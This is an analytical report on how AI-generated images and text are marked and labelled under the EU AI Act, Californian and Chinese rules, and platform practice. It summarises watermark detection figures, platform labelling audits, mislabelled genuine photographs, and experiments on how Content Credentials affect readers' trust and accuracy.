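Another reply is that constant notices would make people stop looking. The European Commission calls this habituation "banner blindness" in its discussion of chatbots, where it advises fitting notices to the context. It says one prominent notice is usually enough, with reminders in riskier situations such as medical or financial advice. Habituation is a good reason not to put the same badge on every AI-retouched holiday photo, but it doesn't show that a realistic picture of a disaster is better without a notice.

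Hidden marks are useful even if the public never sees them. Platforms can read them and add labels, researchers can measure how AI content spreads, and fact-checkers can test suspicious pictures, as they did with the images of Nepal. The Commission names platforms, independent researchers and the media among the beneficiaries. These uses justify requiring the marks, but the marks inform a chat member only if somebody else reads them and acts on the result in time.

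### What the Code of Practice adds

The AI Act leaves much of the engineering to a voluntary code, published on 10 June 2026. Six independent experts wrote it, with more than 187 participants from industry, universities, civil society and elsewhere. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* page describes two sections, which companies can sign separately. In the first, providers commit to marking and detection methods for images, video, audio and text. In the second, deployers commit to labelling deepfakes and public-interest text, with guidance on how labels should look and where they should go. An annex offers deployers an optional EU icon in three variants.

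Signing the code creates no duties beyond those in the Act, but it changes how authorities supervise a company. The guidelines say that if the Commission has assessed the code as adequate, authorities will focus on whether a signatory has carried out the code's measures. They may also count those measures in its favour when they set a fine. A signatory that opts out of a section loses the advantage for that section.

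A company that does not sign the code must show by other means that it complies with the law. The European Commission suggests a "gap analysis", which compares the company's own measures with those in the code. The company should also expect more requests from officials, both for information and for access to test how well its marks work.

This gives companies certainty and authorities something they can check. It also moves supervision towards the parts of transparency that are easiest to verify. The Commission defines an "effective" solution as one that can detect the provider's marks and enable people to tell its AI content from other content. A provider can demonstrate that ability in a laboratory, and the definition does not require the provider to measure whether people outside the laboratory do tell the difference.

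Anyone affected can complain to the national authority, which may then investigate. But a person who never learned that a picture was AI-made has no reason to complain about how the company marked it.

Several large providers have accepted the code. *Google Signs EU AI Content Labeling Code Ahead of AI Act* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported in July that Google would sign it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has signed the provider section.

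### After the December deadline

Systems already on the EU market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to start marking their output. This grace period covered most of the chatbots and image generators people were using in the summer. It has ended, so the marking duty now applies to both old and new systems. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two.

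Providers don't have to mark anything their systems made before 2 August 2026, so unmarked AI pictures from before that date will keep circulating lawfully, and a detector that looks for marks will find none in them.

Enforcement is at an early stage. Poland's AI enforcement office opened on 28 October and was the first national body of its kind in the EU to be fully set up, according to *欧盟AI法案内容标记义务12月2日生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网). The office can inspect companies, order them to correct a breach or stop using a system, and impose fines. According to the same report, common EU technical standards for marking and detailed rules for making detectors work together are still being prepared.

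The Commission's reading at least describes something people can do with images. OpenAI's public checker accepts pictures and audio, so a suspicious chat member could test the flood picture if it came from one of that company's tools. But Stellman (2026), in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*, pointed out in November that Claude now puts a machine-readable signal in much of its text that most people have no way to test for.

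| Provider | Marks in text | Who can check text |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | In the current Claude models and the older ones still on offer | Approved organisations |
| OpenAI | Phased introduction in the EU since October 2026 | Access starts with researchers |

Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* describes the text detector as a "private preview". Eligible organisations include regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups. Some business customers can also use it to check Claude's output for their own compliance. Anyone can use a free tool to check the signed metadata in files, but it does not test text. Anthropic plans to widen access to the detector over time.

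In early October, Ball noted that some older Claude models, including Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, had no text watermark yet. By 3 December, Anthropic listed both as watermarked but warned that the watermark may be unreliable if a developer changes the settings that control how the model chooses its words. Over those two months, the amount of watermarked text grew, but ordinary readers gained no way to check for the watermark.

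OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, published on 5 October, is also cautious, calling text watermarking and detection early technologies with significant limitations. Rijo (2026) reported in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that developers building on OpenAI's models could turn the watermark on immediately, and that text from ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex in the EU would be watermarked within weeks.

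The figures in Rijo's report show why a company might hesitate to give the public a text detector. When set to wrongly flag about 1 percent of unmarked texts, the detector found about 80 percent of marked passages 200 tokens long, but only 17 percent after someone changed a quarter of the words. At that rate, 83 of 100 edited AI passages would come back clean, compared with 99 of 100 unmarked ones. Readers could therefore infer almost nothing from a clean result about who wrote the text, but many would still take it as proof that a human did.

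Security is another reason to restrict access. Someone with unlimited use of a detector can keep rewording a text until the watermark disappears, and someone with the secret key could put the watermark into text the model didn't write.

These are sensible reasons, but they create a problem for the Commission's reading of Article 50. In point 75 the Commission says that a provider must make the means of detection available to "the persons potentially exposed to the content", and in point 77 it assumes that a person who wants to verify something can open a detector. The law's account of an informed person fails by its own standard when someone receives an email written by Claude, suspects that AI wrote it and wants to check. That person has done everything that point 77 requires and still cannot find out.

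A provider has some possible defences for restricting access to its detector. Article 50(2) requires only what is technically feasible, and a watermark must be robust against deliberate attack, which an open detector might make easier. The Commission lets providers use their own detectors until there are common standards, but that allowance does not address whether they can exclude the public. Anthropic presents its restricted access as consistent with its commitments under the code. If authorities accept that view, a signatory could satisfy its supervisors with a detector that most people exposed to the content cannot use.

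### California and China

California and China also combine hidden and visible marks, but they differ on which are compulsory. The think tank CEPA notes that California leaves out text, while China covers it and requires both kinds of label. California's AI Transparency Act was due to apply from 1 January 2026, but Assembly Bill 853 moved the date to 2 August, the day Article 50 began to apply. China's labelling measures took effect almost a year earlier.

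| | California | China |
|---|---|---|
| Content covered | Images, video and audio | Text, images, audio and video |
| Hidden mark | "Latent" disclosure, compulsory for large providers | "Implicit" label in the file's metadata, compulsory |
| Visible mark | "Manifest" disclosure, which large providers must offer to users as an option | "Explicit" label, compulsory for content that could mislead the public |
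| In force since | 2 August 2026 | 1 September 2025 |

In California, the friend who made the flood picture would have chosen whether to include a visible notice for the people in the chat. A friend who wanted the picture to pass as real would have left the notice out. The latent disclosure would remain, but it would help only someone who used the detection tool that the law requires large providers to offer.

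Under the Chinese rules, the generator would normally put a visible label on the picture. The label would survive a screenshot, which destroys metadata, but anyone could crop it out. China also requires users who publish AI content through an online service to declare it, so a private person who posted the picture publicly would have to declare it there but not in the EU.

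## Whether a marked file gets a visible label on social media

When someone posts the flood picture publicly, the platform's software can read the generator's hidden mark and show viewers a notice in plain words. People scrolling past would learn, without opening a detector, that AI made the scene. This requires the platform to look for the mark, decide that it justifies a label and put the label where people will see it. If somebody downloads the picture and posts it elsewhere, the copy also needs a mark that the next platform can read.

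### From the mark to the notice

A platform can miss a correct mark because it looks for a different format. IPTC worked out how this happens from a March 2026 audit by Indicator, an online publication about digital deception. Meta AI used an ordinary photo metadata field to record that an image was AI-made. OpenAI and Google put the same information inside a C2PA manifest, but used different versions of the standard. Instagram appeared to read the ordinary field and ignore manifests, while LinkedIn did the reverse. Pinterest read both, but could handle only OpenAI's simpler manifests. A correctly marked Meta AI image could therefore get a label on Instagram but not on LinkedIn. IPTC recommends that generators write the information in both places.

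A platform that reads the mark may not show users a label. Andy Parsons of Adobe, a driving force behind C2PA, told Indicator in October 2025 that platforms sometimes use C2PA data internally without displaying it.

Platforms also rely on creators to declare AI content. According to Rijsbosch and colleagues, in August 2026 TikTok and YouTube required creators to label realistic AI content, Instagram required labels for realistic video and audio but not for still images, and X had no such rule. Instagram's rules did not require a person who posted the flood picture that month to label it, so any notice depended on Instagram's software.

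### What the Digital Services Act expects

The main EU rules on platform labels are in the Digital Services Act (DSA). It requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as harm to elections or public security. One possible measure, listed in Article 35(1)(k), is to put "prominent markings" on realistic generated or manipulated images, audio and video that falsely appear authentic, and to give users an easy way to indicate such content.

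A platform may choose other measures, so a missing label does not in itself break the law. But the European Commission's 2024 guidelines on elections recommend clear labels for this content. They also recommend that a label stay on when others share the post on the same platform, as *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* explains. Instagram, TikTok and YouTube have signed a code of conduct on disinformation that commits them to detecting manipulative AI content and warning users about it.

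Outsiders can't easily check how often platforms label synthetic content. The DSA requires platforms to report their moderation decisions to a public database, and by late April 2026 they had filed about 153 million statements tagged "synthetic media". About 130 million of these were for removals and 1.4 million were for labels. But platforms may label posts without reporting it, and the tag doesn't prove that they acted because the content was synthetic, so the database can't replace tests on the platforms themselves.

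### The September upload test

On 21 September 2026, Rijsbosch and colleagues tested what platforms do with newly generated files. They asked ten AI tools for a realistic image and video of a person walking down a street, and got nine images and eight videos because some tools made only one of the two. They used four free tools to check each file for marks, posted it from an empty account and looked for a label 24 hours later. They posted only the videos to YouTube.

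Fifteen of the 17 files carried machine-readable signals. The platforms labelled 36 of the 59 uploads, or 61 percent. The table also shows how many of the AI labels in the researchers' separate sample of public posts were visible without opening the description.

| Platform | Test uploads labelled | AI labels visible directly on public posts | Platform's own label data in downloaded test files |
|---|---|---|---|
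| Instagram | 14 of 17 (82%) | 60% | Largely absent |
| TikTok | 10 of 17 (59%) | 100% | Consistently present |
| X | 7 of 17 (41%) | 100% | Largely absent |
| YouTube | 5 of 8 (63%) | 82% | C2PA data in some files |

The 61 percent figure includes seven uploads of two files with a visible watermark but no machine-readable mark, both from the company Luma. The platforms labelled 34 of the other 52 uploads, or 65 percent. About a third of the marked uploads got no label, even though nobody had cropped, compressed or screenshotted the files beforehand.

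A valid signature did not guarantee a label. TikTok lists C2PA metadata among its detection methods, but it did not label either OpenAI file, even though a public checker could verify both manifests. X labelled everything from Grok, Gemini, OpenAI and Runway and nothing from Adobe or CapCut, although the files from all six had verifiable manifests. YouTube did not label the videos from Grok and OpenAI. It did label the Luma video, and Instagram labelled the Luma image, so these platforms must sometimes use evidence other than metadata, possibly the picture itself or the visible watermark.

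The test was too small to rank platforms with similar scores. One more label would have raised YouTube's score by 12.5 percentage points, so its small lead over TikTok is weak evidence of a real difference. All the uploads came from a single new account over a short period, and established accounts might get different results. The large number of misses is still informative, because these were ordinary files from popular tools and the platforms had ample opportunity to read them.

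### What happens to copies

Before deleting the posts, the researchers downloaded the files again. An ordinary viewer could save Reels from Instagram, anything from TikTok and images from X, but for YouTube the researchers had to use its creator tools. The platforms had stripped most of the original signals, leaving only those that OpenAI's and Google's checkers could still find, presumably watermarks.

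TikTok was the only platform that consistently wrote its own AI label into downloaded files, both as ordinary metadata and as a C2PA record. The next platform can read that label even if the original manifest is gone. An AI-generated Reel saved from Instagram would probably have no metadata showing that AI made it, so the next platform would have to find a watermark or analyse the video.

*AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality*, a report by Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues (2025) for the research group AI Forensics, describes a video that lost its label when it moved to another platform. A YouTube channel that specialised in AI-made explosions posted a clip of what looked like a nuclear blast. The creator disclosed in the description and hashtags that it was synthetic, and YouTube displayed a notice. The clip later appeared on TikTok without a label, presented as real footage from Iran. The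 Commission's advice on keeping labels would not have helped the TikTok viewers, because it covers only sharing within one platform.

### What people meet in their feeds

The upload test shows how platforms treat files with intact marks, but many people edit or copy files, or deliberately remove the marks from them, before posting. Rijsbosch and colleagues therefore also collected 10,722 public posts at the end of August 2026 to find out how often viewers see labels in practice. They searched for 15 words connected with risks to society, such as "war", "storm" and "politician", and five connected with AI, such as "deepfake". Three of the researchers then examined a random sample of 500 posts, 125 from each platform, and at least two of them judged each post.

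The researchers identified 177 posts as wholly or partly generated or manipulated. Of these, 75 were deepfakes under their reading of the EU's definition, including 43 found through the risk-related words. Only 14 of those 43, or 33 percent, carried one of the platform's AI labels. The researchers call these labels "platform-applied" in the paper's abstract, but they also counted labels that creators had switched on themselves, so the platform's software alone may have labelled fewer than 14. Deepfakes with available view counts had a median of 160,000 views.

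With only 43 deepfakes in the sample, the true rate for similar posts could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 47 percent. The 33 percent measures how often viewers of deepfakes get a label. It can't be used to work out how often platforms label marked files, because the sample doesn't show why the other 29 deepfakes had no label. Some may have lost their marks before upload, some may never have had any, and the platforms may have ignored the marks on the rest.

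Labels were more common on posts found through the AI-related words. Creators who write "madewithai" in a caption are probably more willing to declare AI use and less likely to remove marks, although the researchers could not confirm this. If this is right, labels are most common on posts whose captions already hint to viewers that AI was used.

The posts were hard to judge. Pairs of coders agreed on 79 to 98 percent of the main decisions, which is moderate to substantial agreement after correcting for chance, and settled the rest by discussion. They classified a post as generated only when they saw clear signs, so they probably missed the most convincing fakes. The measured labelling rate could therefore be too high or too low, depending on whether platforms label those fakes less or more often than obvious ones.

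Comparisons between platforms are even weaker, because the researchers collected only short videos from Instagram and YouTube but both images and videos from X, and each platform provides different label data. They did not count deepfakes that platforms had already removed or try to judge whether any platform had broken the law.

### Where the label goes

Some AI labels appear only in a post's description, which takes one or two clicks to open. In the full sample, these made up 40 percent of the AI labels on Instagram and 18 percent on YouTube. TikTok and X put all their labels directly on the post. Like the menu entry in Google Messages, a label in the description mostly reaches people who already want to check, so it is hard to see how it could count as one of the DSA's "prominent markings".

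Advertisements follow a similar pattern. Meta says that when an advertiser creates or substantially edits an ad with Meta's own generative tools, the "AI info" notice goes in the three-dot menu. The notice appears beside the word "Sponsored" only if the image includes a photorealistic AI-generated person. If an insurer used these tools to make a picture of an empty flooded street, the notice could therefore be in the menu, although viewers might be just as likely to think the flood was real as they would a generated person.

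Placement can also vary by device. In June 2025, Stanusch and colleagues found that Instagram's website displayed no AI labels, even for posts that had one in the app. The website was showing labels by August 2026. They also criticised TikTok for accepting a hashtag or a line in the description as disclosure, since the app cuts off long descriptions. Their later study of accounts that post AI content in bulk, *Agentic AI Accounts* (Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues, 2025), eases this concern. Among accounts that disclosed AI in the description, 85 percent did so within the first 80 characters, where viewers could see it. Most of the posts had no disclosure anywhere, which was the larger problem.

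### What improved after 2025

For its first audit, released in October 2025, Indicator published 516 posts with AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labelled 169 of them, or 33 percent. TikTok labelled videos from its own AI tool but none from other tools. Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own generators.

For the second audit, in March 2026, Alexios Mantzarlis of Indicator posted more than 200 files made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67 percent, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled only 15 of 105 and was the only platform that had not improved. Whether a file got a label could depend on which device Mantzarlis used to upload it.

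By September, Instagram had gone from last place to first among the platforms in the newer test. The two tests used different tools, which could explain some of the change. But if we count only the five Google, Meta and OpenAI files in the September test, Instagram labelled all of them and TikTok labelled three, missing the two from OpenAI. Instagram also labelled files from Grok, which had C2PA metadata but no SynthID watermark, so it may have started reading C2PA metadata.

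AI Forensics studied posts that were already online, so its results are more comparable to those from the August sample than to those from the upload tests. In June 2025, Stanusch and colleagues examined top search results for 13 hashtags in Spain, Germany and Poland. About half of the AI content they found on TikTok had a label or a creator disclosure. On Instagram, they found only 13 AI posts, and three had a label. In August and September 2025, they found that 55 percent of posts from the bulk AI accounts on TikTok had no label or disclosure, and that TikTok itself had labelled only 1.38 percent.

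The clearest improvement since then is that platforms now apply many labels themselves, without waiting for the creator. In the August 2026 sample, creators had added about 37 percent of TikTok's AI labels and 42 percent of Instagram's. YouTube introduced an internal detection system in May 2026, and the share of its posts with labels rose sharply for uploads from the third quarter. Better detection may explain the rise, but so could more AI uploads or more creators disclosing their AI use.

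There is less reason to think that viewers of deepfakes are much better protected. The 33 percent labelled in 2026 is lower than the roughly 50 percent AI Forensics found on TikTok in 2025, but the newer study looked only at realistic deepfakes on sensitive subjects across four platforms. We therefore can't tell from these figures whether labelling has improved or declined.

### Genuine photographs with AI labels

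Platforms also make the opposite mistake and put AI labels on photographs of real scenes. Meta introduced its "Made with AI" label in May 2024. Photographer Peter Yan soon asked the head of Instagram why it had appeared on a real photograph of Mount Fuji, which he had only cleaned up in Photoshop. PetaPixel's *Instagram Photos Are Being Labeled ‘Made With AI’ When They’re Not* (2024) also showed a photograph of the Galata Tower in Istanbul that got the label after Photoshop's Generative Fill tool removed a speck of dust. Instagram had revealed only that it used "industry-standard indicators". In *This is What Makes Instagram Flag Your Photo as ‘Made With AI’* (2024), PetaPixel tried to work out which Photoshop tools triggered the label.

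The Galata Tower photo had been edited with a generative tool in Photoshop, so metadata recording this would have been accurate. Meta's mistake was to apply a label that described the whole picture because of a small edit. *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback*, Meta's own account for Partnership on AI, acknowledges that even minor AI edits triggered the label, which surprised many creators.

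Meta changed the label's wording to "AI info". According to Engadget's *Meta changes its labels for AI-generated images after complaints from photographers*, the company accepted that the old wording did not always match people's expectations or give enough context. The new wording is harder to call false but gives viewers less information, because it can apply to both a photograph with one speck removed and an entirely invented image of a flood.

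To correct the labelling of wrongly labelled photographs, Meta later moved the notice for content that people had edited, but not generated, with AI into the post's menu. This spares photographers an embarrassing label, but it also makes serious edits harder to notice, and it contributed to the placement problem that auditors later found. For example, if someone used AI to fill the street with water in a genuine photograph of a dry street, Instagram might treat the result as an edited photograph.

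The errors continued after the renaming. In September 2026, *Instagram's AI detection is a mess (again)* (gen-ai.news, 2026) reported that Instagram had put an AI label on images whose backgrounds users had removed with the design tool Canva, but had failed to label images that AI had generated. The Spanish news site Qué! reported the same two errors in *Etiquetas de IA en Instagram* (2026). The codebook that Rijsbosch and colleagues based on the European Commission's guidelines lists deleting a background and removing dust spots as standard edits. By that measure, neither the Canva images nor the photograph of the Galata Tower needed a label.

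Vít explains in *Když fotíte realitu a sociální síť vidí AI*, an article on the Czech technology site Root.cz, that modern phones combine several exposures, reduce noise and sometimes reconstruct detail. A photograph from a Google Pixel phone may therefore carry data that leads X to label it as made with AI, even if the owner never edited it.

In a small test, *Why is "Made with AI" automatically added to my X posts?* (2026) found that X's automatic label could appear or fail to appear whether or not an image had C2PA metadata, and that users could not remove it. YouTube lets creators remove a label that came from its internal detection system, but not one based on more reliable signals. Creators can therefore correct the detector's mistakes, but dishonest creators can also remove correct labels.

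These reports do not show how often platforms mislabel real photographs. The September upload test used only AI files, so it could not reveal false labels. In the annotated sample, five posts had an AI label even though the researchers found no clear signs of AI. The platforms may have mislabeled these posts, or the researchers may have missed convincing fakes.

Mistakes of both kinds may soon hurt creators more. According to *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling* (Hutchinson, 2026), Instagram announced on 2 December 2026 that it would stop recommending realistic AI photos and videos that lack a label, which puts more of the responsibility on creators. The penalty affects suggestions to people who don't follow the account, such as posts in Explore, according to *Instagram and Facebook Will Penalize Unlabeled Realistic AI Content* (Torres, 2026). The penalty gives creators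 a reason to label still images, which Instagram's August rule did not cover. But Instagram can penalise only the AI content it recognises. If it mistakes a real photograph of a flood for AI, the photographer may have to choose between accepting a false label and reaching fewer people.

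## Whether Content Credentials change trust or accuracy

Content Credentials could help a photographer convince people that a flood picture falsely labelled as AI is real, but only if readers notice the badge and understand it. If the badge raised readers' trust in real and fake pictures alike, they would be no better at telling the two apart.

### The browser padlock

Web browsers began showing a padlock for some sites in the 1990s. The padlock meant that the connection was encrypted, so nobody between the browser and the site could read or change the data. A fake bank could also encrypt its connection and get the same padlock, so the padlock did not show that a site was honest.

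*It builds trust with the customers*, by von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark, describes a 2021 survey by Google's Chrome team that asked 1,880 Chrome users in the United States what the padlock icon meant. Of these, 74 percent took it to mean that "the website is secure", and 51 percent thought it meant that it was safe to enter data there. Only 11 percent chose just the correct meaning. Another 59 percent chose it along with incorrect ones, and 30 percent did not choose it.

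The participants also judged a picture of an unfamiliar online shop, and the padlock icon affected their trust in it. The share who said they would probably continue with an order fell from 74 percent to 50 percent when the researchers removed the padlock. Among people who mentioned the padlock in their reasons, 88 percent of those who misunderstood it found the shop trustworthy, compared with 75 percent of those who understood it.

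Of the people who remarked that the padlock was missing, only 17 percent would have continued with the order. That rose to 78 percent after the researchers showed them Chrome's information panel, which labelled the connection secure. Von Zezschwitz and colleagues see this as a reason to put details in a panel. But the panel gave no evidence that the shop was honest, so much of the new confidence was as poorly founded as people's confidence in the icon.

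Chrome's designers had already tried to find a clearer icon. *Rethinking Connection Security Indicators* (Harris, Walker and colleagues, 2016) tested forty icons and seven short phrases on thousands of people, and Chrome adopted three of the paper's designs. Five years later, 11 percent of people understood exactly what the padlock meant.

Browsers also had a badge for sites whose owners had passed a stricter identity check. This badge was closer to Content Credentials because it told users who was behind a site. In *The Web's Identity Crisis*, Chrome researchers described a large field experiment in which removing the badge left most measures of user behaviour unchanged. They also tried 14 variations on how browsers display identities and addresses, and none significantly changed how well people understood who ran a login page or how secure it was.

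In May 2023 Chrome announced that it would replace the padlock with a "tune" icon, the symbol many apps use for settings. Chromium Blog's *An Update on the Lock Icon* (2023) gives the team's reasons. Over 95 percent of the pages people loaded in Chrome on Windows were encrypted, so the padlock no longer distinguished a page from most others. Reading the padlock as a sign that a site was trustworthy was also dangerous, because nearly all phishing sites had one. The team wanted an icon that did not imply "trustworthy" and was more obviously clickable. Chrome kept its warnings for unencrypted connections.

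Publishers can't yet do what browsers do now, which is to leave secure sites unmarked and warn about the rest. That works only because so few sites are insecure. Almost no news images have a manifest yet, so a warning on every picture without one would be useless. Publishers have to mark the pictures that do have one, as browsers marked secure sites in the 1990s, with the same risk that readers will misread the mark. However, a credential can contain much more information than a padlock, including who signed the picture and how it was edited, which readers can see if they open it.

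### Four levels of detail

C2PA advises designers not to make definitive claims about whether content is authentic, and to give people the record so they can judge for themselves. Since a full record would overwhelm most readers, it recommends four levels:

| Level | What it shows | Who it is for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An icon or short text indicating that credentials exist and whether they passed the checks | Everyone who sees the content |
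| 2 | A summary, including the signer, the time and how the content was first made | Typical readers |
| 3 | The full history, including edits and the material that went into the content | Readers who want to explore |
| 4 | Every technical detail, usually in a separate tool | Journalists, forensic experts and lawyers |

Level 1 has the padlock's weakness, because one small symbol stands for a narrow technical result. The explanations that would prevent a misreading come later. At levels 2 and 3, for example, C2PA wants designers to separate details a device recorded from details a person typed in. This could alert readers to a made-up location on a flood picture, but only if they look beyond the icon. The guidance also calls level 2 a "confidence signal", which is hard to reconcile with leaving the judgement to the reader.

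Media Cluster Norway's *Increasing Trust With Media Provenance In Newsrooms* reports one of the few published figures on how many people notice a Content Credentials icon. The broadcaster TV 2 and Project Reynir, a campaign to bring C2PA to 80 percent of the Norwegian media industry, showed 2,032 people a new icon, an "i" in an outline like that of the official "cr" badge. Sixty percent did not notice it, and 28 percent specifically identified it.

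Media Cluster Norway considers this close to a good balance between visibility and distraction, and a newsroom that doesn't want to spoil its pictures may agree. But most readers would miss the icon and learn nothing from it, and test participants probably look harder than people reading the news.

Most participants understood the "i" icon. 79 percent said it meant they could get more information about the content, and only 5 percent thought it meant somebody had verified the content as authentic. This is much better than the padlock's result, and it suggests that people infer less from an "i" than from a lock. Participants also preferred the "i", with 64 percent choosing it and 3 percent choosing the official "cr".

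People can know that an icon leads to information without understanding that information. The Norwegian test didn't check whether they understood it. When asked for their opinion of the second level, 81 percent said it made it easier to separate real from fake, but they weren't tested on separating real pictures from fake ones.

### The first test of trust and accuracy

Feng, Ritchie and colleagues (2023) did test accuracy in *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions*. The team, from the University of Washington, the BBC and Adobe, recruited 595 people in the US and UK and showed each of them a mock Twitter feed with nine posts. Three posts came from news outlets, and the fact-checking site Snopes had investigated the pictures or videos in most of the others.

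Five of the posts were honest, meaning that the picture or video matched the accompanying claim. Of the four misleading posts, two were composites of material from several sources, and two were unedited but came with false claims. One of the unedited posts was a photograph of a meteor that seemed to be falling into a volcano, although it had probably landed about ten kilometres away.

Participants rated how much they agreed with each claim and how much they trusted each image on five-point scales. They then saw the same posts with a C2PA icon that opened a panel of provenance details, and rated everything again. About half saw only complete, valid records. The rest saw a mixed feed in which some records were incomplete because an edit was missing, or invalid because someone had tampered with them. The table shows the average change in agreement.

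| Record shown | Honest claims | Misleading claims |
|---|---|---|
| In order, like every other record in the feed | +0.02 | −0.35 |
| In order, in a mixed feed | +0.20 | −0.25 |
| Incomplete | −0.45 | −0.86 |
| Invalid | −1.24 | −0.57 |

In the first row, belief in misleading claims fell while belief in honest ones hardly changed, so people became better at telling them apart. Most of the benefit came from composite pictures, where agreement with the false claim fell by 0.92 points for a lifestyle picture and 0.82 for pictures on national topics. Readers could see in the panel that someone had combined several pictures, and could see the originals. This is the strongest evidence that credentials can make people more accurate, and the improvement depended on what the record contained rather than on the badge.

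Credentials were much less useful for unedited pictures with false claims. Across the unedited lifestyle posts, agreement rose by 0.21 points but accuracy did not improve. This can happen only if people believed misleading claims more, as well as honest ones. A clean record probably made a false claim look more credible. The same danger arises when someone forwards a signed photograph of an old flood as news.

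The most worrying result is in the last row, where an invalid record reduced belief in honest claims more than twice as much as belief in misleading ones. Feng and colleagues assigned the feeds at random, so the fairest comparison is between people who saw the same genuine news article with different records. Trust in the article's image fell by 1.13 points more when the record was invalid than when it was in order. For another article, which had an incomplete record in the mixed feeds, the gap was 0.48 points.

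Marking the record incomplete did not help people reject the misleading picture either. Agreement with the picture's claim fell by 0.86 points, but it did not differ significantly between people who saw the record marked incomplete and people who saw it in order. In both cases, the panel revealed that the picture was a composite.

Participants' comments help explain the harm to honest posts. Two participants mistook a fault in the record for a fault in the image. One liked the colour change because it "indicated there could be a problem with the image", although the colour referred to the record. The other wanted to replace "incomplete credentials" with something like "unreliable source".

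Readers can reasonably doubt a picture after a warning about tampering. But a validator can also mark a manifest invalid after somebody resizes a picture, so a site that displayed every failed check could regularly make readers distrust genuine photographs. Feng and colleagues add that people might damage records deliberately. For example, someone could break the manifest of a genuine flood photograph and repost it to discredit it.

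Participants rated their understanding of the new features at 4.11 out of 5. They did not take a test, so the rating measures how well they thought they understood, as the researchers acknowledge. Neither the three icon designs nor the four names, which included "Content Credentials" and "Content History", made a significant difference.

The experiment also had weaknesses. Everyone rated the posts first without credentials and then with them. No comparison group rated them twice without credentials, so some of the changes may have come from people reconsidering their first ratings. Each kind of faulty record appeared on only one or two posts. The researchers invented plausible signers and details to match what Snopes had found. They showed everyone a picture of the icon beforehand, and some participants said they would not have noticed it otherwise.

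### Trust in six news outlets

The largest experiment measured only trust. Trattner, Forstner and colleagues surveyed 6,114 adults in Norway, the UK and the US in late 2024 for *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in News Platforms Across Western Countries*, published in 2026. Each person saw six news article previews on a phone screen, three from an outlet that had scored well in an earlier survey of public trust and three from one that had scored badly. In the UK, these were BBC News and *The Sun*.

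The researchers varied what appeared below the image. Some previews had no credentials, and some had only the Content Credentials logo and name. Others added the source, date, location and a note on edits. The fullest version also described how the image had been verified and edited. The table gives the average gain over previews with no credentials, in points on seven-point scales.

| Outcome | Average without credentials | Logo only | Source details | Full details |
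|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the news source | 3.91 | +0.13 | +0.29 | +0.50 |
| Credibility of its images | 4.06 | +0.09 | +0.54 | +0.77 |
| Perceived transparency | 3.12 | +0.37 | +1.51 | +2.01 |

All nine gains were statistically significant. The gain in transparency was the largest and least surprising. The transparency score came from seven statements, such as whether it was clear who had created the image and when, so people were largely confirming that the panel contained what the researchers had put there. Image credibility combined ratings of how fair, accurate and unbiased the outlet's images were, so it recorded people's opinions about accuracy without testing it.

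The full panel raised trust by half a point, a modest but useful gain. That is nearly half of the 1.05-point gap in trust between high-trust and low-trust outlets when no credentials were shown. The logo had a much smaller effect, and in the US it did not raise trust at all.

Each extra level of detail helped the low-trust outlets by about 0.05 points more than the high-trust ones. Age, gender, political views and general trust in the media did not detectably change the effect. Trattner and colleagues found that the gain in source trust disappeared once they accounted for image credibility. They conclude that credentials improve people's opinion of the images, which then improves their opinion of the outlet. This is plausible, but they randomly assigned only the credentials, not people's opinions of the images, so the order of cause and effect is less certain than the overall gain.

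### What the trust figures leave out

Trattner and colleagues excluded AI-generated images and used only stock and editorial ones. Participants never had to tell a genuine picture from a fake, so the experiment cannot show whether credentials make people more accurate. The same panel might have raised trust in a fake photo of a flood by the same half point.

The researchers invented details for the panels when information about an image was not public, and they used the same placeholder text in the sections on edits. This was a reasonable way to keep the previews consistent, but it means that people rewarded the outlets partly for information that nobody had verified, and they could not tell which parts those were.

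The panels were also unusually hard to miss. They lay open below the image, while C2PA recommends starting with a small icon and letting people choose to see more. The researchers accept that the prominent display probably made the credentials seem more effective. A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. If a share p of readers opened the full panel and everyone else saw only the logo, the average gain in trust would be

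0.13 + p × (0.50 − 0.13)

If 5 percent of readers opened the panel, the gain would be about 0.15 points. Even this estimate assumes that everyone else notices the logo and that people who open panels react like the study's participants.

The order of the questions may have increased the effect too. Before rating their trust in the outlet, participants had to say for each image whether it was clear who had made it and whether anyone had verified or edited it. These questions, which ordinary readers are not asked, prompted people with a panel to go back and read it and reminded people without one of what they had not been told.

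Media Cluster Norway, which manages Project Reynir, says that the project commissioned the study. The paper's acknowledgements also list Project Reynir as a source of support, alongside the Research Council of Norway. A campaign for C2PA therefore helped pay for the best-known evidence that C2PA builds trust. The funding doesn't make the figures wrong, and the researchers have made their data and materials public. But it may help explain why the study measured trust in news brands, which matters most to a newsroom deciding whether to adopt the standard.

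Later summaries have made the results sound broader. Adobe Research (2026) wrote in August that Content Credentials "help people determine the trustworthiness of an image", citing independent research. It gave the Norwegian-led experiment by Trattner and colleagues as an example, and correctly reported that perceived transparency, credibility and source trust all rose. But that experiment included no untrustworthy images, so it could not show whether Content Credentials help people reject them. The experiment by Feng and colleagues comes closer to supporting the claim, but two of the researchers worked for Adobe, and faulty records made participants disbelieve honest posts.

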